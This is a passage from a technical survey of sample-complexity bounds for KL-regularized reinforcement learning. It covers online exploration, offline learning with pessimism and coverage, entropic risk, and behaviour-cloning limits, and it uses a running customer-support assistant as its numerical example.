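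### Learning from whole episodes

For online exploration, where the learner has to reach a state before it can learn anything there, the known fast-rate guarantees are much weaker.

Tiapkin and colleagues gave the first one, with an algorithm called RL-Explore-Ent that is designed to imitate a generative model. For every combination of a state and a step (42 for the internet assistant), it sets an artificial reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and runs a standard learning algorithm to find policies that get there. It then mixes all these policies, collects fresh episodes with the mixture, estimates the transitions and solves the penalised problem. RL-Explore-Ent needs on the order of H⁸S⁴A/(βε) episodes. Almost all of them go into finding the policies, which takes H²S times as many episodes as the final data collection, or 252 times as many for the assistant. Because the data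 do not depend on the real reward, the learner can reuse them if the reward changes.

A follow-up, *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023), reduces the requirement to H⁵S²A/(βε) episodes with an algorithm called UCBVI-Ent+. It begins with optimistic planning. After each episode, it adds the usual bonus for rarely tried actions and computes the best penalised policy for the inflated values, which leads the learner to states that are either good or poorly understood.

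Optimistic planning alone does not collect enough data on unlikely actions for this proof. Tiapkin and colleagues' bound depends on the largest error over all actions in a state, including those the learner rarely takes. If the optimistic policy almost always asks a question in some state, the learner sees few handovers there, and the handover may be the action with the largest error.

UCBVI-Ent+ therefore deviates from the optimistic policy at no more than one step per episode. It keeps an upper and a lower limit on the value of each action, and before each episode it picks one of H + 1 plans at random. One plan follows the optimistic policy throughout. Each of the others follows it except at a single step, where it takes the action with the widest interval between its limits. A six-turn conversation has seven plans, so the algorithm deviates on turn three in about one conversation in seven.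 The stopping rule depends on the squares of the interval widths. After n visits, a width is roughly proportional to 1/√n and its square to 1/n, which gives the 1/ε rate.

The same paper extends the method to problems with too many states to list. In a linear MDP, a known list of d numbers describes each state-action pair, and both the reward and the next-state probabilities are linear in those numbers. The extended algorithm, LSVI-UCB-Ent, needs order H⁵d²/(βε) episodes, regardless of the number of states. A tabular MDP is the special case d = SA, for which UCBVI-Ent+ needs fewer episodes by a factor of A.

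*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner can get a fast rate without these deliberate deviations. Its algorithm, KL-LSVI-UCB, fits action values by regression, adds a bonus for optimism and plays the policy that maximises the penalised value. As in the bandit algorithm KL-UCB, optimism limits the loss at each step to 1/β times an average squared error that gives little weight to actions the learner seldom plays.

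To apply this to many steps, Zhao and colleagues change the optimal policy into the learner's policy one step at a time. Two neighbouring policies in this sequence differ only at one step, so comparing them is a one-step problem. Each squared error at that step contains the errors of all later steps, and bounding these sums adds a factor of H² to the result. Over T episodes, the regret is at most of order

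(H²/β) · d · log(MTH/δ).

Here M is the number of candidate value functions, counting the possible bonuses, and d measures how often the learner can still mispredict new data, summed over the H steps. Averaging over episodes gives a sample complexity of order H²d log M/(βε).

This H² is not directly comparable with the H⁵ of UCBVI-Ent+, because Zhao and colleagues scale rewards so that action values lie between 0 and 1. Allowing a reward of 1 on every step rescales both the regret and β, which adds two factors of H. Since d is a sum over steps, it adds a third, so the horizon enters as H⁵ here too. The result also assumes that the candidate functions include the true action values and remain adequate after each step of backward planning.

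### The fast rate can lose to the slow one

The fast online guarantees have large factors of H and S, so they improve on the slow rate only at very small errors. Tiapkin and colleagues also analysed a simpler algorithm, UCBVI-Ent, whose guarantee has a leading term of H³SA/ε² episodes. UCBVI-Ent+ has a better guarantee than UCBVI-Ent only when ε is below β/(H²S), and RL-Explore-Ent only when ε is below β/(H⁵S³). For the internet assistant with β = 0.2, these thresholds are about 0.0008 and 0.00000007, on a scale that goes up to 6.

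| Algorithm | Rate in episodes | H = 6, S = 7, A = 3, β = 0.2, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| UCBVI-Ent | H³SA/ε² | 453,600 |
| UCBVI-Ent+ | H⁵S²A/(βε) | 57 million |
| RL-Explore-Ent | H⁸S⁴A/(βε) | 605 billion |

With a generative model, the penalty starts to help as soon as ε falls below β. Either learning online is inherently harder when there is a penalty, or the online analyses are loose. The benchmarks showed that, without a penalty, exploration doesn't increase the leading term for step-dependent problems, so loose analysis probably accounts for much of the difference. Only a lower bound can establish how much, and Liu's comparison of known results lists no β-dependent lower bound for online MDPs.

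### Is the conjectured online rate too low?

Tiapkin and colleagues conjectured that the optimal online rate is H²SA/(βε) episodes. This formula is attractive partly because it becomes H³SA/ε², the benchmark for ordinary reward, when β is about ε/H.

Liu's results offer some further support. In a step-dependent problem, the state includes the step number, so a trajectory can never return to the same state-action pair. Errors at different pairs are independent and partly cancel, which removes the factor of H that loops cause. Liu proves that the error in this case is at most of order H²/(βN) once N is large. When Liu unrolled each loop into a chain of separate states, the constant grew as H to the power 2.06, compared with 3.07 for the loops. An error of ε therefore takes about H²/(βε) draws for each of the HSA combinations of step, state and action, or H³SA/(βε) transitions in total. An episode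 contains H transitions, so if all of them are equally useful, the total is H²SA/(βε) episodes, as conjectured.

But in some problems only one transition per episode is useful. One example keeps the good and bad states from the lower bound of Domingues and colleagues, but the single important choice in each episode arises at a random step in the first half and in a random state. Each combination of step, state and action has its own unknown probability of success. There are again about HSA unknown probabilities, and each episode provides one sample from one of them.

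Suppose the learner cannot detect a bias of x in these coins. The bias changes an action's value by about Hx, and when this change is smaller than β, the resulting loss is of order (Hx)²/β. Setting the loss equal to ε gives x² = βε/H². Detecting such a bias takes about 1/x² = H²/(βε) tosses of each coin, so the learner needs about H³SA/(βε) episodes, which is H times the conjectured rate.

This is only a sketch. A full proof would have to make all the coins uncertain at once, as Ji and colleagues do for bandits. If the sketch is right, the conjectured rate is too low for step-dependent transitions, the setting Tiapkin and colleagues study. When the transitions are the same at every step, there are only SA coins, and the sketch gives the conjectured rate, H²SA/(βε).

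By analogy with Liu's formula, a natural candidate for the step-dependent case is H³SA/(ε · max{ε, β}) episodes. It also agrees with the benchmark for ordinary reward, because setting β to ε/H, which is smaller than ε, gives H³SA/ε². For the internet assistant with β = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the candidate gives 226,800 episodes and the conjecture gives 37,800. In the fast regime, the guarantee for UCBVI-Ent+ is H²S times the candidate, or 252 times for the assistant.

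### Entropic risk is a different problem

Another line of work also studies "entropic" best-policy identification and often uses the symbol β, but there β measures attitude to risk. With θ in its place, the objective is

(1/θ) ln E[e^(θR)],

where R is the total reward of an episode. A positive θ favours a small chance of a large reward, a negative θ gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and as θ approaches 0 the objective becomes the ordinary expected reward. Consider a policy that earns 6 in one conversation out of a hundred and nothing in the rest. Its expected reward is 0.06, but with θ = 1 its entropic value is 1.61.

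Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, prove upper and lower bounds for online learning that match up to logarithmic factors when ε is small. Both are of order

SAH · e^(|θ|G) / (θ²ε²)

episodes when |θ|G is large, where G is the greatest total reward that any episode can produce. The best earlier upper bound, which Essakine and Vernade trace to loose handling of the exponentials, grew as e^(2|θ|H).

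The exponential growth is unavoidable because rare events can determine which policy is best. When θ is positive, a total reward of G that occurs with probability e^(−θG) adds as much to the expectation as a guaranteed reward of zero. The learner must observe these events to estimate their probability, and they occur about once in e^(θG) episodes. If G is 6, as it can be for the internet assistant, the full bound exceeds the ordinary one by a factor of about 11 at θ = 1, 1,100 at θ = 2 and 200,000 at θ = 3.

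The two objectives are easy to confuse because both arise from treating control as inference, where one assumes that the agent behaved well and infers which trajectories were likely. This gives the KL-regularised objective if chance events keep their true probabilities, but an entropic-risk objective with θ = 1/β if the inference can also change those probabilities, as though the agent had been lucky.

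Liu compares the entropic and KL-regularised policies in a small example. One action gives a certain reward of 1/4 per step. The other gives a reward of 1 per step with probability q, and otherwise nothing. H/β is 32, and q is either 0 or 1/8,900,000. The entropic policy almost always takes the certain reward if q is 0, but almost always gambles if q is 1/8,900,000. With fewer than about 3 million draws per pair, any estimate of its probability of gambling is wrong by at least 0.3 on average in one of the two cases. The KL-regularised policy's probability of gambling differs between the cases by less than one in a million.

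## How much recorded data is needed when the learner cannot explore?

A learner with a fixed dataset cannot check a doubtful estimate by trying the action again, so what it can learn depends on which actions the people or policies that produced the data chose. For example, if support workers almost never transferred customers to a technician, even a million call logs may contain too few transfers to learn when a transfer helps.

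### Coverage and pessimism

Suppose the assistant makes a single choice between proposing a fix, which has an expected reward of 0.4, and handing over, which has an expected reward of 0.8. The workers in the dataset handed over 5 per cent of the time, the reference policy does the same, and β = 0.1. The best penalised policy then hands over 74 per cent of the time. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, across actions, of how often the target policy takes an action to how often that action appears in the data. Here C is 0.74/0.05, or about 15.

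Poor coverage makes most of the records nearly useless. If each observed reward has noise of variance 1 and the learner uses the average reward for each reply in the formula for the best policy, it needs about 20,000 records to reduce the expected loss to 0.001. Only about 1,000 of those show a handover, and almost all the uncertainty comes from having so few of them. If the reference policy were the same but the records were split evenly between the two replies, about 3,800 would be enough.

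The standard protection against sparse data is pessimism. The learner lowers each estimate by an amount that shrinks as records accumulate, then acts as if the lowered estimates were true. In their work on forward KL, Zhao and colleagues subtract √(4 ln(2SA/δ)/N) from the average reward of an action with N records, which makes every estimate almost certainly too low. With 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, this lowers the estimate for the handover by 0.19 and the estimate for the fix by 0.04. The learner then hands over only 40 per cent of the time and loses about 0.025. Without pessimism, it would lose about 0.002 on average.

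Pessimism can do harm on an easy problem, but it helps when many actions are rarely recorded and some of them look excellent by luck. An online learner can be optimistic because it soon tries an overrated action and learns that it is worse than estimated. An optimistic offline learner gets no new data to correct the estimate, so it would go on choosing that action indefinitely.

Pessimism also reduces what the data have to cover. When every estimate is too low, the loss is at most 1/β times the average squared error under the best policy, rather than under the learned policy. The data therefore need to cover only the best policy's actions well, a condition called single-policy coverage. An action with N records has a squared error of about 1/N, and N is about n times the action's frequency in the data. If the best policy takes each action at most C times as often as it appears in the data,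 each of the SA state-action pairs adds at most C/n to the average, so the loss is at most of order SAC/(βn).

### For one decision, the bounds meet

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, prove that no method can do substantially better. In their setting, a context such as a prompt arrives at random, the learner makes one decision, and the reference policy has collected the data. With S contexts and A actions, the number of records needed is of order

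SAC / (ε · max{ε, β}).

As before, the fast rate applies when ε is below β and the slow rate when it is above.

If we treat each turn of the assistant's conversation as a separate decision, then SA = 21. With C = 5, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 105,000 records. Earlier bounds put the number between 35,000 and 2.2 million. The old upper bound came from an analysis of general reward functions, which multiplied a measure of coverage by the logarithm of the number of candidate functions. When every context and action has its own unrelated reward, both quantities contain a factor of SA, so the bound included it twice. The old lower bound came from problems with only two actions, so it had no factor of A.

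In the fast regime, Ji and colleagues recover the factor of A in much the same way as for online bandits, by making the rewards of many actions uncertain at once. The factor is harder to explain in the slow regime, because the corresponding rate without a penalty is SC/ε², which has no A.

The difference arises when several actions tie for best. Suppose there are 30 actions, each appears equally often in the data, and 10 of them are equally good and better than the rest. An unpenalised learner can aim for any one of the ten, which gives C = 30. With even a tiny KL penalty, the best policy spreads over all ten in proportion to the reference, which gives C = 3. C falls by a factor of ten, but finding a good action is no easier, because each action still has only n/30 records. The factor of A compensates for the smaller C. Having many good actions also makes a random guess more likely to succeed,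 and Ji and colleagues find that about two thirds of the actions are bad in the hardest case.

The two bounds match only up to logarithmic factors, and the lower bound for the fast regime requires C to be at most e^(1/(4β)). Some limit on C is unavoidable, because the penalty keeps C below e^(1/β) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. But at β = 0.1, the lower bound covers C only up to about 12, while C could reach about 22,000.

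### Other penalties change the role of coverage

KL is one of a family of penalties called f-divergences, which have the form

Σ π_ref(a) · f(x(a)), where x(a) = π(a)/π_ref(a).

The curvature of f determines how much coverage matters. When the errors are small, the loss is at most about 1/(2β) times the sum of π_ref(a) · error(a)²/f″(x(a)), where x(a) is evaluated at the best policy. A more strongly curved penalty makes the policy change less in response to errors, so they do less damage. If the reference policy collected the data, the squared error is about 1/(n · π_ref(a)), and π_ref cancels. Each pair then adds about 1/(n · f″(x)) to the sum, where x is at most C.

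| Penalty | f(x) | 1/f″(x) | Records sufficient for small ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | (x − 1)² | 1/2 | SA/(βε) |
| KL from the learner to the reference, the usual direction | x ln x | x | SAC/(βε) |
| KL from the reference to the learner (forward KL) | −ln x | x² | SAC²/(βε) |

The first row represents all penalties whose curvature stays above some positive constant. Zhao and colleagues report that their earlier work established a tight 1/ε rate for these penalties. As the sum shows, coverage drops out because the penalty is strong enough to stop the policy from relying heavily on actions that rarely appear in the data. The curvature of the usual KL penalty decreases as x grows, and that of forward KL decreases faster.

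For forward KL, Zhao and colleagues proved the upper bound in the last row in May 2026, along with a lower bound of order SA/(βε). The two bounds match in S and A, but the upper bound has a factor of C² that the lower bound lacks. The hard problems in their lower-bound proof all have a uniform reference policy. Zhao and colleagues also leave open the exact value of β at which the slow rate takes over, and whether forward KL needs single-policy coverage at all.

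The missing factor could be very large. In the two-reply example, suppose that handovers make up one record in 10,000. Under the usual KL penalty, the best policy hands over about half a per cent of the time, so C is about 54. Forward KL mainly penalizes a policy for abandoning what the reference does, and adding a rare action incurs little penalty. The best policy under it hands over 75 per cent of the time, so C is 7,500 and C² is about 56 million.

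A rough calculation suggests that the C² factor is real, but only for very small errors. The calculation replaces the rare handover with two equally good and equally rare replies. Under forward KL, the best policy gives each action a probability of βπ_ref/(λ − r), where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the two rare replies, λ − r is only β/C, so reward errors of that size are enough to change how the policy divides its probability between them. For smaller reward errors, the curvature formula gives a loss of order C²/(βn), so reaching a loss of ε takes about C²/(βε) samples. This applies when ε is below about β/C. Above that level, pessimism already guarantees a loss of ε with about C/ε² samples, which is fewer. If the sketch is right, the switch to the fast rate under forward KL happens when ε is near β/C rather than β.

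### With many steps, errors travel backwards

In a task with several steps, poor data on one state also makes the estimates for the earlier states that lead to it less accurate. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) gave the first fast rates for Q-learning from recorded episodes. Q-learning processes the transitions one at a time, moving its estimate for each recorded action part of the way towards the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state.

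The pessimistic version subtracts an allowance from each of these targets. It also never lets an estimate fall: since every estimate is almost certainly too low, the highest one so far is the most accurate. This algorithm needs on the order of H⁷SAC/(βε) transitions. Without pessimism, the guarantee is

H⁸SAC · e^(H(H+1)/β) / (βε).

The exponential comes from comparing the learner's policy with the best one. With L steps left, an action's value lies between 0 and L, so an estimate can be off by as much as L. Errors of that size can change the ratio between the two policies' probabilities by a factor of e^(2L/β), and the proof multiplies these factors over all the steps. For the six-turn assistant, the exponent is 2 × (6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1)/β = 42/β. At β = 0.1, the product has 183 digits. With pessimism, the proof avoids this multiplication because it can measure every error along the best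 policy's path, as in the one-step case.

Raising β would also shrink the exponential factor, but it would make the problem trivial. At β = 42 the factor is only e, but the reference policy is already within 0.27 of the best value, on a scale that goes up to 6. Hao and colleagues prove no lower bounds, so their results do not show that a method without pessimism must incur an exponential factor.

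Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, supplied a lower bound in November. It concerns discounted problems with K state-action pairs, and data in which the pairs come from a fixed distribution. When C is at least 4 and ε is small, some problems require on the order of

KCH³ / (ε · max{ε, β})

transitions. This is the generative-model rate multiplied by C. The hard problems again use pairs of loops, but now each loop gets only about a C-th of its fair share of the records.

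Pessimistic soft value iteration estimates the transitions and then plans with a lowered value for every state-action pair. Let Z be the total reduction in reward from this pessimism along one trajectory of the best policy. Liu proves that the loss is at most twice the average of Z²/β or Z, whichever is smaller. The power of H in this bound depends on how the algorithm sets the reductions.

Future rewards can total H, so a simple allowance for a pair with N records is H/√N. Over H steps, these allowances add up to H²/√N, whose square is H⁴/N. A more careful allowance replaces H with the observed spread of what happens next. The squares of these spreads add up to only about H² along a trajectory, so the allowances total at most about H^(3/2)/√N, whose square is H³/N. Liu's simulations used problems where theory predicted that losses would grow as H³ with the simple allowance and H² with the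 careful one. The measured exponents were 3.06 and 2.16.

However, the proof for the careful allowance works only under a strong penalty.

| Penalty and target error | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| β ≥ 1.4H | KCH³/(βε) | KCH³/(βε) |
| ε ≤ β < 1.4H | KCH³/(βε) | KCH⁴/(βε) |
| β < ε | KCH³/ε² | KCH⁴/ε² |

The question therefore remains open for β below 1.4H, or more precisely below about 1.31H, where the argument fails. This range includes most penalties anyone would want to use. At β = 1.4H, the best policy makes any action at most about twice as likely as it is under the reference policy. For the assistant, the bounds match only when β is at least 8.4, while the total reward for a conversation is at most 6. At β = 0.1, with C = 5 and ε = 0.01, the rates put the number of transitions needed between 23 million and 136 million. The rate of Hao and colleagues gives 29 billion, partly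 because it covers transition probabilities that change from step to step.

The missing factor of H is probably a weakness of the proof. Liu gets H³ for every β, provided each relevant pair has at least order H records. This result closes the gap when ε is below β. Liu also notes that Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) reached H³ with no penalty, using the same kind of allowance. It would be odd if the rate were H³ at both extremes but worse in between.

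### When the reference policy made the records

Developers often collect data by running the reference policy. The penalty then helps with coverage because it keeps the best policy close to the one that generated the data.

How much it helps depends on whether the environment is random. When a language model writes text, the environment is deterministic, because the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token. For such problems with a fixed number of steps, the best policy gives any trajectory at most e^(H/β) times its reference probability. This bound depends on the greatest possible total reward rather than on a product of per-step factors, but it can still be huge. With H = 6 and β = 0.1, it is about 10²⁶.

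With random transitions, no such cap holds in general. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is the trajectory's total reward, minus the value of the starting state, plus a term for bad luck, all divided by β. The bad-luck term sums how much worse each new state was than the action's average outcome, so a long run of bad luck can make the ratio arbitrarily large.

Liu's example is a chain of decisions. At each link, the reference policy chooses "go" half the time. Going wins a large reward with probability 1/2 and otherwise leads to the next link, while quitting earns nothing. If the best policy goes with probability 0.7, it reaches the next link with probability 0.35, compared with 0.25 for the reference. After ten links, it is 29 times as likely as the reference to still be in the chain, and after twenty, 837 times as likely.

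But the ratio grows in a regular way. Since 0.25 is 0.35 to the power 1.32, the reference policy's chance of reaching any given link is the best policy's chance raised to that power. Liu proves that a power law of this kind always holds. If an event on a trajectory has probability p under the best policy, its probability under the reference is at least

e^(−2.75H/β) · p^(1 + 6H/β).

When β is ten times H, an event that happens to the best policy 1 per cent of the time is guaranteed to appear in at least about one in 2,100 reference trajectories. When β equals H, the guaranteed frequency falls below one in a thousand trillion, which is too low to be useful in practice.

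When β is at least 1.4H, the power law is enough for learning, with no assumption about C. Learning then takes at most about H · (KH³/(βε))^(1 + 6H/β) transitions, ignoring logarithms. Liu also shows that the power of 1/ε must increase somewhat when β is at least H, but the proved increase is at most about 0.14H/β, far below the 6H/β in the upper bound. With the constants in the proof, the proved increase has a large effect only when H/ε exceeds about ten million.

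The plug-in method, which treats observed frequencies as the true probabilities and is optimal with a generative model, can also fail on reference data. Suppose a support company has logs of 10,000 calls. In half of them, the workers gave a standard reply, which works three times out of four. In the other half, they improvised, each time picking at random from 10,000 possible replies, each of which works half the time. A reply that works earns a reward of 1 on every later step, the effective horizon is 20, and β is 0.4.

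Coverage looks excellent, with C about 2, because the best policy almost always gives the standard reply, which appears in half the logs. But about 1,700 of the improvised replies appear in the logs with no failures, usually because someone tried them only once. The plug-in method treats these as certain to succeed and almost always picks one, so it succeeds in about half its calls instead of three quarters. Liu proves that in problems of this kind the method loses at least 0.09γH on average, which is 1.7 here, where a successful call is worth 19.

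The pessimistic method avoids this error because it subtracts an allowance larger than H when a reply has only one record, which reduces the estimate to zero even if that record happened to be good. The standard reply has about 5,000 records, so its estimate keeps most of its value.

The failure needs both a small β and a very large number of rare replies. In the theorem, that number grows with the dataset. If the set of replies were fixed, each would eventually appear in the data often enough for the plug-in method to correct its mistake. A strong penalty also limits the damage, since at β = H a lucky reply's apparent advantage over the standard one raises its relative probability by less than 30 per cent. Liu does not know whether pessimism is needed when β is that large. In the simulations described above, with β = 8H, the plug-in method lost less than either pessimistic version.

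## How many demonstrations does imitation need?

Unlike the datasets in the previous section, demonstrations usually contain no rewards, so a learner with nothing else can only try to imitate the expert. Its loss is the expert's expected total reward minus its own, whether or not the expert is optimal.

### One mistake can spoil the rest of an episode

Behaviour cloning fits a policy to the states the expert visited, but the policy then acts in states that its own actions produce. Suppose an experienced support worker always finds the fault before proposing a fix, and an assistant trained on the worker's transcripts once proposes a fix too early. The customer resets a working router, and the conversation enters a state that appears in no transcript. The assistant has nothing to copy there, so it is likely to make another mistake, a pattern researchers call compounding error.

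Ross and Bagnell described the effect in 2010 with a calculation. Suppose the clone makes a mistake with probability p on each step and earns nothing from its first mistake onward. A first mistake on step t loses the reward for that step and all later ones, H − t + 1 steps in total, so the expected loss is roughly pH²/2 when p is small. With p = 0.02, the assistant loses an average of 0.41 turns of working connection in a six-turn conversation and 25.6 in a sixty-turn one. If each mistake affected only its own turn, the average losses would be 0.12 and 1.2 turns.

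This calculation doesn't show how many demonstrations a learner needs, because p depends on the data. It also leaves open whether a better method could avoid the H². In Ross and Bagnell's example of the problem, behaviour cloning matches the expert perfectly after a single demonstration.

### A finite number of states

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, settled both points for problems with S states. They first assume a deterministic expert, who always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. A clone that copies the actions it has seen can therefore go wrong only in states missing from the demonstrations.

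If the expert visits a state with probability q at some step, all N demonstrations miss it with probability (1−q)^N. The state therefore adds at most q(1−q)^N to the expected chance of a mistake at that step. This product never exceeds 4/(9N), because the data almost certainly include common states, and rare states seldom come up. Adding up the S states gives at most 4S/(9N) per step, and compounding multiplies this by at most H². The expected loss is therefore at most

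(4/9) · SH²/N.

For the internet assistant, a thousand demonstrations guarantee an expected loss of at most 0.11 turns. The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions because one visit to a state reveals the expert's choice there.

No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The proof uses a problem in which one state is common and S − 2 states are rare, each appearing with probability 1/(N+1) per step. The expert's action leads to a fresh draw from these same states, while any other action leads to a bad state that gives no reward for the rest of the episode. At any given step, the demonstrations miss a particular rare state about 37 per cent of the time, so the learner has to guess what to do there. The lower bound holds even if the learner can query the expert while it acts.

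A deterministic expert thus allows the fast rate, at which an error of ε takes SH²/ε demonstrations. With S = 10, A = 4, H = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is 2,500 demonstrations. The benchmark for learning by trial and error, H³SA/ε², gives 500,000 episodes for the same values. In *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) conclude from this comparison that a good expert is much more useful than a reward signal.

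### Recovering from mistakes when the transitions are known

A learner that knows how the environment responds to each action, for instance from an accurate simulator, can plan how to recover from a mistake. A self-driving car with this knowledge can work out how to steer back onto the road even if it has never seen the expert leave it.

The 2020 paper's algorithm for this case, MIMIC-MD, splits the demonstrations in half. It copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half. Many policies do this and differ only in the remaining states. To choose among them, MIMIC-MD uses the trajectories in the second half that reach at least one of those remaining states. It picks the policy that, after reaching such a state, visits each state and takes each action about as often as the expert did.

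Only a fraction SH/N of the expert's trajectories enter a gap, so the distribution estimated from the second half has very little total mass. Estimating a mass of SH/N spread over S states from about N samples gives a total error of about √(S · (SH/N) / N) = S√H/N at each step. Over H steps, this adds up to SH^(3/2)/N, which is smaller than the error of plain cloning by a factor of √H.

The 2020 paper proved a lower bound of SH/N for this setting. The 2021 paper added a lower bound of H^(3/2)/N for problems with at least three states by showing that imitation with known transitions is about as hard as estimating the expert's value. Together, the papers settle the power of H but leave a gap in the dependence on S.

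Knowing that the expert is optimal also helps when the transitions are known. In any three-state problem with rewards only at the end, Rajaraman and colleagues achieve an error of order 1/N, regardless of the horizon. If the expert may be suboptimal, no algorithm can reliably get below order √H/N on such problems. When the transitions are unknown, assuming that the expert is optimal doesn't improve the worst case.

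### Policies too large for a table

A language model or a robot controller has far too many possible states to list. Foster, Block and Misra's *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) therefore measures difficulty by the size of a policy class Π, a set of candidate policies that includes the expert's. It studies cloning with the logarithmic loss, which adds ln(1/π(a|s)) for each action a that the expert took in a state s. Language models learn to predict the next token with the same loss.

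For a deterministic expert and a reward of at most 1 per step, the loss is at most

8H · ln(2|Π|/δ) / N

with probability 1 − δ. This grows linearly with the horizon, whereas the standard analysis of cloning gives H² · log|Π|/N.

The proof treats each demonstration as one draw from a distribution over whole trajectories. A trajectory's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for every policy, so minimising the logarithmic loss is the same as choosing the policy that makes the observed trajectories most likely. Standard results on maximum likelihood then show that the clone's trajectory distribution q is close to the expert's distribution p in squared Hellinger distance,

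Σ ( √p(τ) − √q(τ) )² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / N,

where the sum runs over trajectories τ. The horizon doesn't appear here because N demonstrations are N draws, however long each one is.

To turn this distance into lost reward, let ρ be the probability that the clone and the expert disagree at least once in an episode. ρ is the same whichever of them is acting, because they take the same actions and face the same distribution of states until they first disagree. The clone's mistakes can take it to unfamiliar states only after that, when the episode already counts toward ρ. An episode without a disagreement loses no reward, and any other loses at most H, so the loss is at most Hρ. When the expert is deterministic, ρ is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance, which gives the bound above.

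The older analysis loses a factor of H because it combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. If a clone's mistakes are scattered, about one per bad episode, every demonstration offers H chances to detect them, and the error rate per step is correspondingly low. If the mistakes are concentrated in a few episodes that go wrong at almost every step, compounding can't make those episodes much worse.

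Minimising the number of mistakes on the demonstrations gives the same rate as minimising the logarithmic loss, provided that every policy in Π is deterministic and the learner finds one that makes no mistakes. If training stops slightly short of the optimum, the extra factor of H can return when minimising mistakes, but not when minimising the logarithmic loss. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) concludes more broadly that, in the worst case, imitation is essentially the same problem as learning the expert's trajectory distribution in Hellinger distance.

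### The two results agree

A bound of order H · log|Π|/N is consistent with the lower bound of SH²/N because a policy class can itself grow with the horizon. A deterministic policy that may use a different rule at every step chooses one of A actions for each of SH combinations of state and step. There are A^(SH) such policies, so ln|Π| = SH ln A. The bound then becomes SH² ln A/N, which is the tabular rate times ln A. With S = 10, A = 4 and H = 5, ln|Π| is about 69, and an error of 0.1 takes about 3,470 demonstrations, compared with 2,500 at the tabular rate.

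The second factor of H therefore comes from learning a separate rule for each step. In the tabular hard problem, a learner that sees the expert handle a rare state at step two still can't infer what the expert would do there at step five. If the expert follows one rule throughout, ln|Π| falls to S ln A, and about 690 demonstrations are enough. Neural networks usually share their parameters across steps, so the smaller rate is often the relevant one.

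The remaining factor of H is unavoidable. Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound of order H/N with only two states, two actions and two candidate policies. A loss of this size can arise when one episode in N begins in a rare state and stays there until the end. If the demonstrations miss that state, the learner has to guess the expert's action, and a wrong guess loses the whole episode's reward.

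All these guarantees assume that Π contains the expert's policy. If the best policy in the class disagrees with the expert on a fraction α of steps, the guarantee for minimising mistakes includes a term of order H²α, which more data doesn't remove. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that, for language models, the data contain enough information to avoid amplifying this error as H grows, but computationally efficient algorithms can achieve only part of the possible improvement.

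### Experiments with longer horizons

To test the effect of the horizon, Foster and colleagues trained a neural network as the expert, then trained a new network of the same design to imitate it. They scaled rewards so that the expert's average total was at most 1. On this scale, their theory predicts that the loss won't depend on the horizon unless the expert's policy becomes more complex.

| Task | Effect of a longer horizon on the loss |
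|---|---|
| Walker2d, a simulated walking figure | Almost none |
| BeamRider, an Atari game | Slightly smaller loss |
| Car, steering around obstacles on a grid | Slightly larger loss |
| Dyck, closing nested brackets in the right order | Clearly larger loss |

The first two tasks, with horizons from 50 to 500 steps, support the theory most directly, because the expert stayed the same as the episodes got longer. For the bracket task, Dyck, Foster and colleagues trained a new expert for each length, and longer sequences required more complex experts. Their measure of complexity, based on the size of the network's weights, rose sharply with length for Dyck and only a little for Car. This fits the theory, but the measure is only a rough proxy for log|Π|.

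A longer episode also contains more state-action pairs, which may explain the improvement in BeamRider. In the first two tasks, the researchers made the expert always choose its preferred action, so those results apply only to deterministic experts.

### When the expert's choices vary

Human experts don't always respond to the same situation in the same way. For a stochastic expert, the bound of Foster and colleagues is of order

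σ · √(log|Π|/N) + H · log|Π| · log N / N.

Here σ² measures how much the expert's own random choices affect the total reward. It is the sum, over the steps of the expert's trajectory, of the variance of the action's value under the expert's policy. Since σ is at most H, the worst case is H√(log|Π|/N), which is the slow rate.

The slow rate appears because small errors in a probability are hard to detect. If a deterministic expert always asks a question and a clone does so 99 per cent of the time, the squared Hellinger distance between them is about 0.01. If the expert asks half the time and the clone 51 per cent of the time, the squared distance is only about 0.0001. Both clones are off by one percentage point, but detecting the second error takes about a hundred times as much data.

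No algorithm can avoid this in general. For some problem with three states and two candidate policies, the loss is at least of order H/√N with probability at least 1/8, so a reliable learner needs about H²/ε² demonstrations. The coin argument explains why. Suppose the first reply decides the whole conversation, and the expert chooses one of two replies slightly more than half the time. N demonstrations cannot reveal a preference smaller than about 1/√N. The learner also can't protect itself by exaggerating the preference, because it doesn't know which reply earns more. Later summaries often leave out the horizon. For example, *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists this lower bound as 1/ε².

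Rajaraman and colleagues nevertheless prove a fast rate for stochastic experts. A clone that copies the observed frequencies has an expected loss of order SH² log N/N. The two results are compatible because a clone can also do better than a suboptimal expert. Suppose the expert gives the better of two replies half the time. In a hundred demonstrations, the observed frequency is typically off by about five percentage points in either direction. The clone is therefore about as likely to beat the expert as to fall short, and the gains and losses cancel in the average, though a developer who trains only one clone can still get a bad one. Foster and colleagues think the fast average rate is unlikely to extend from tabular policies to general policy classes.

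Cao and Xie (2026) note in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that the slow lower bound applies when the expert may be suboptimal. An optimal expert randomises only between equally good actions, so σ is zero and the fast rate applies.

### Closeness to the expert

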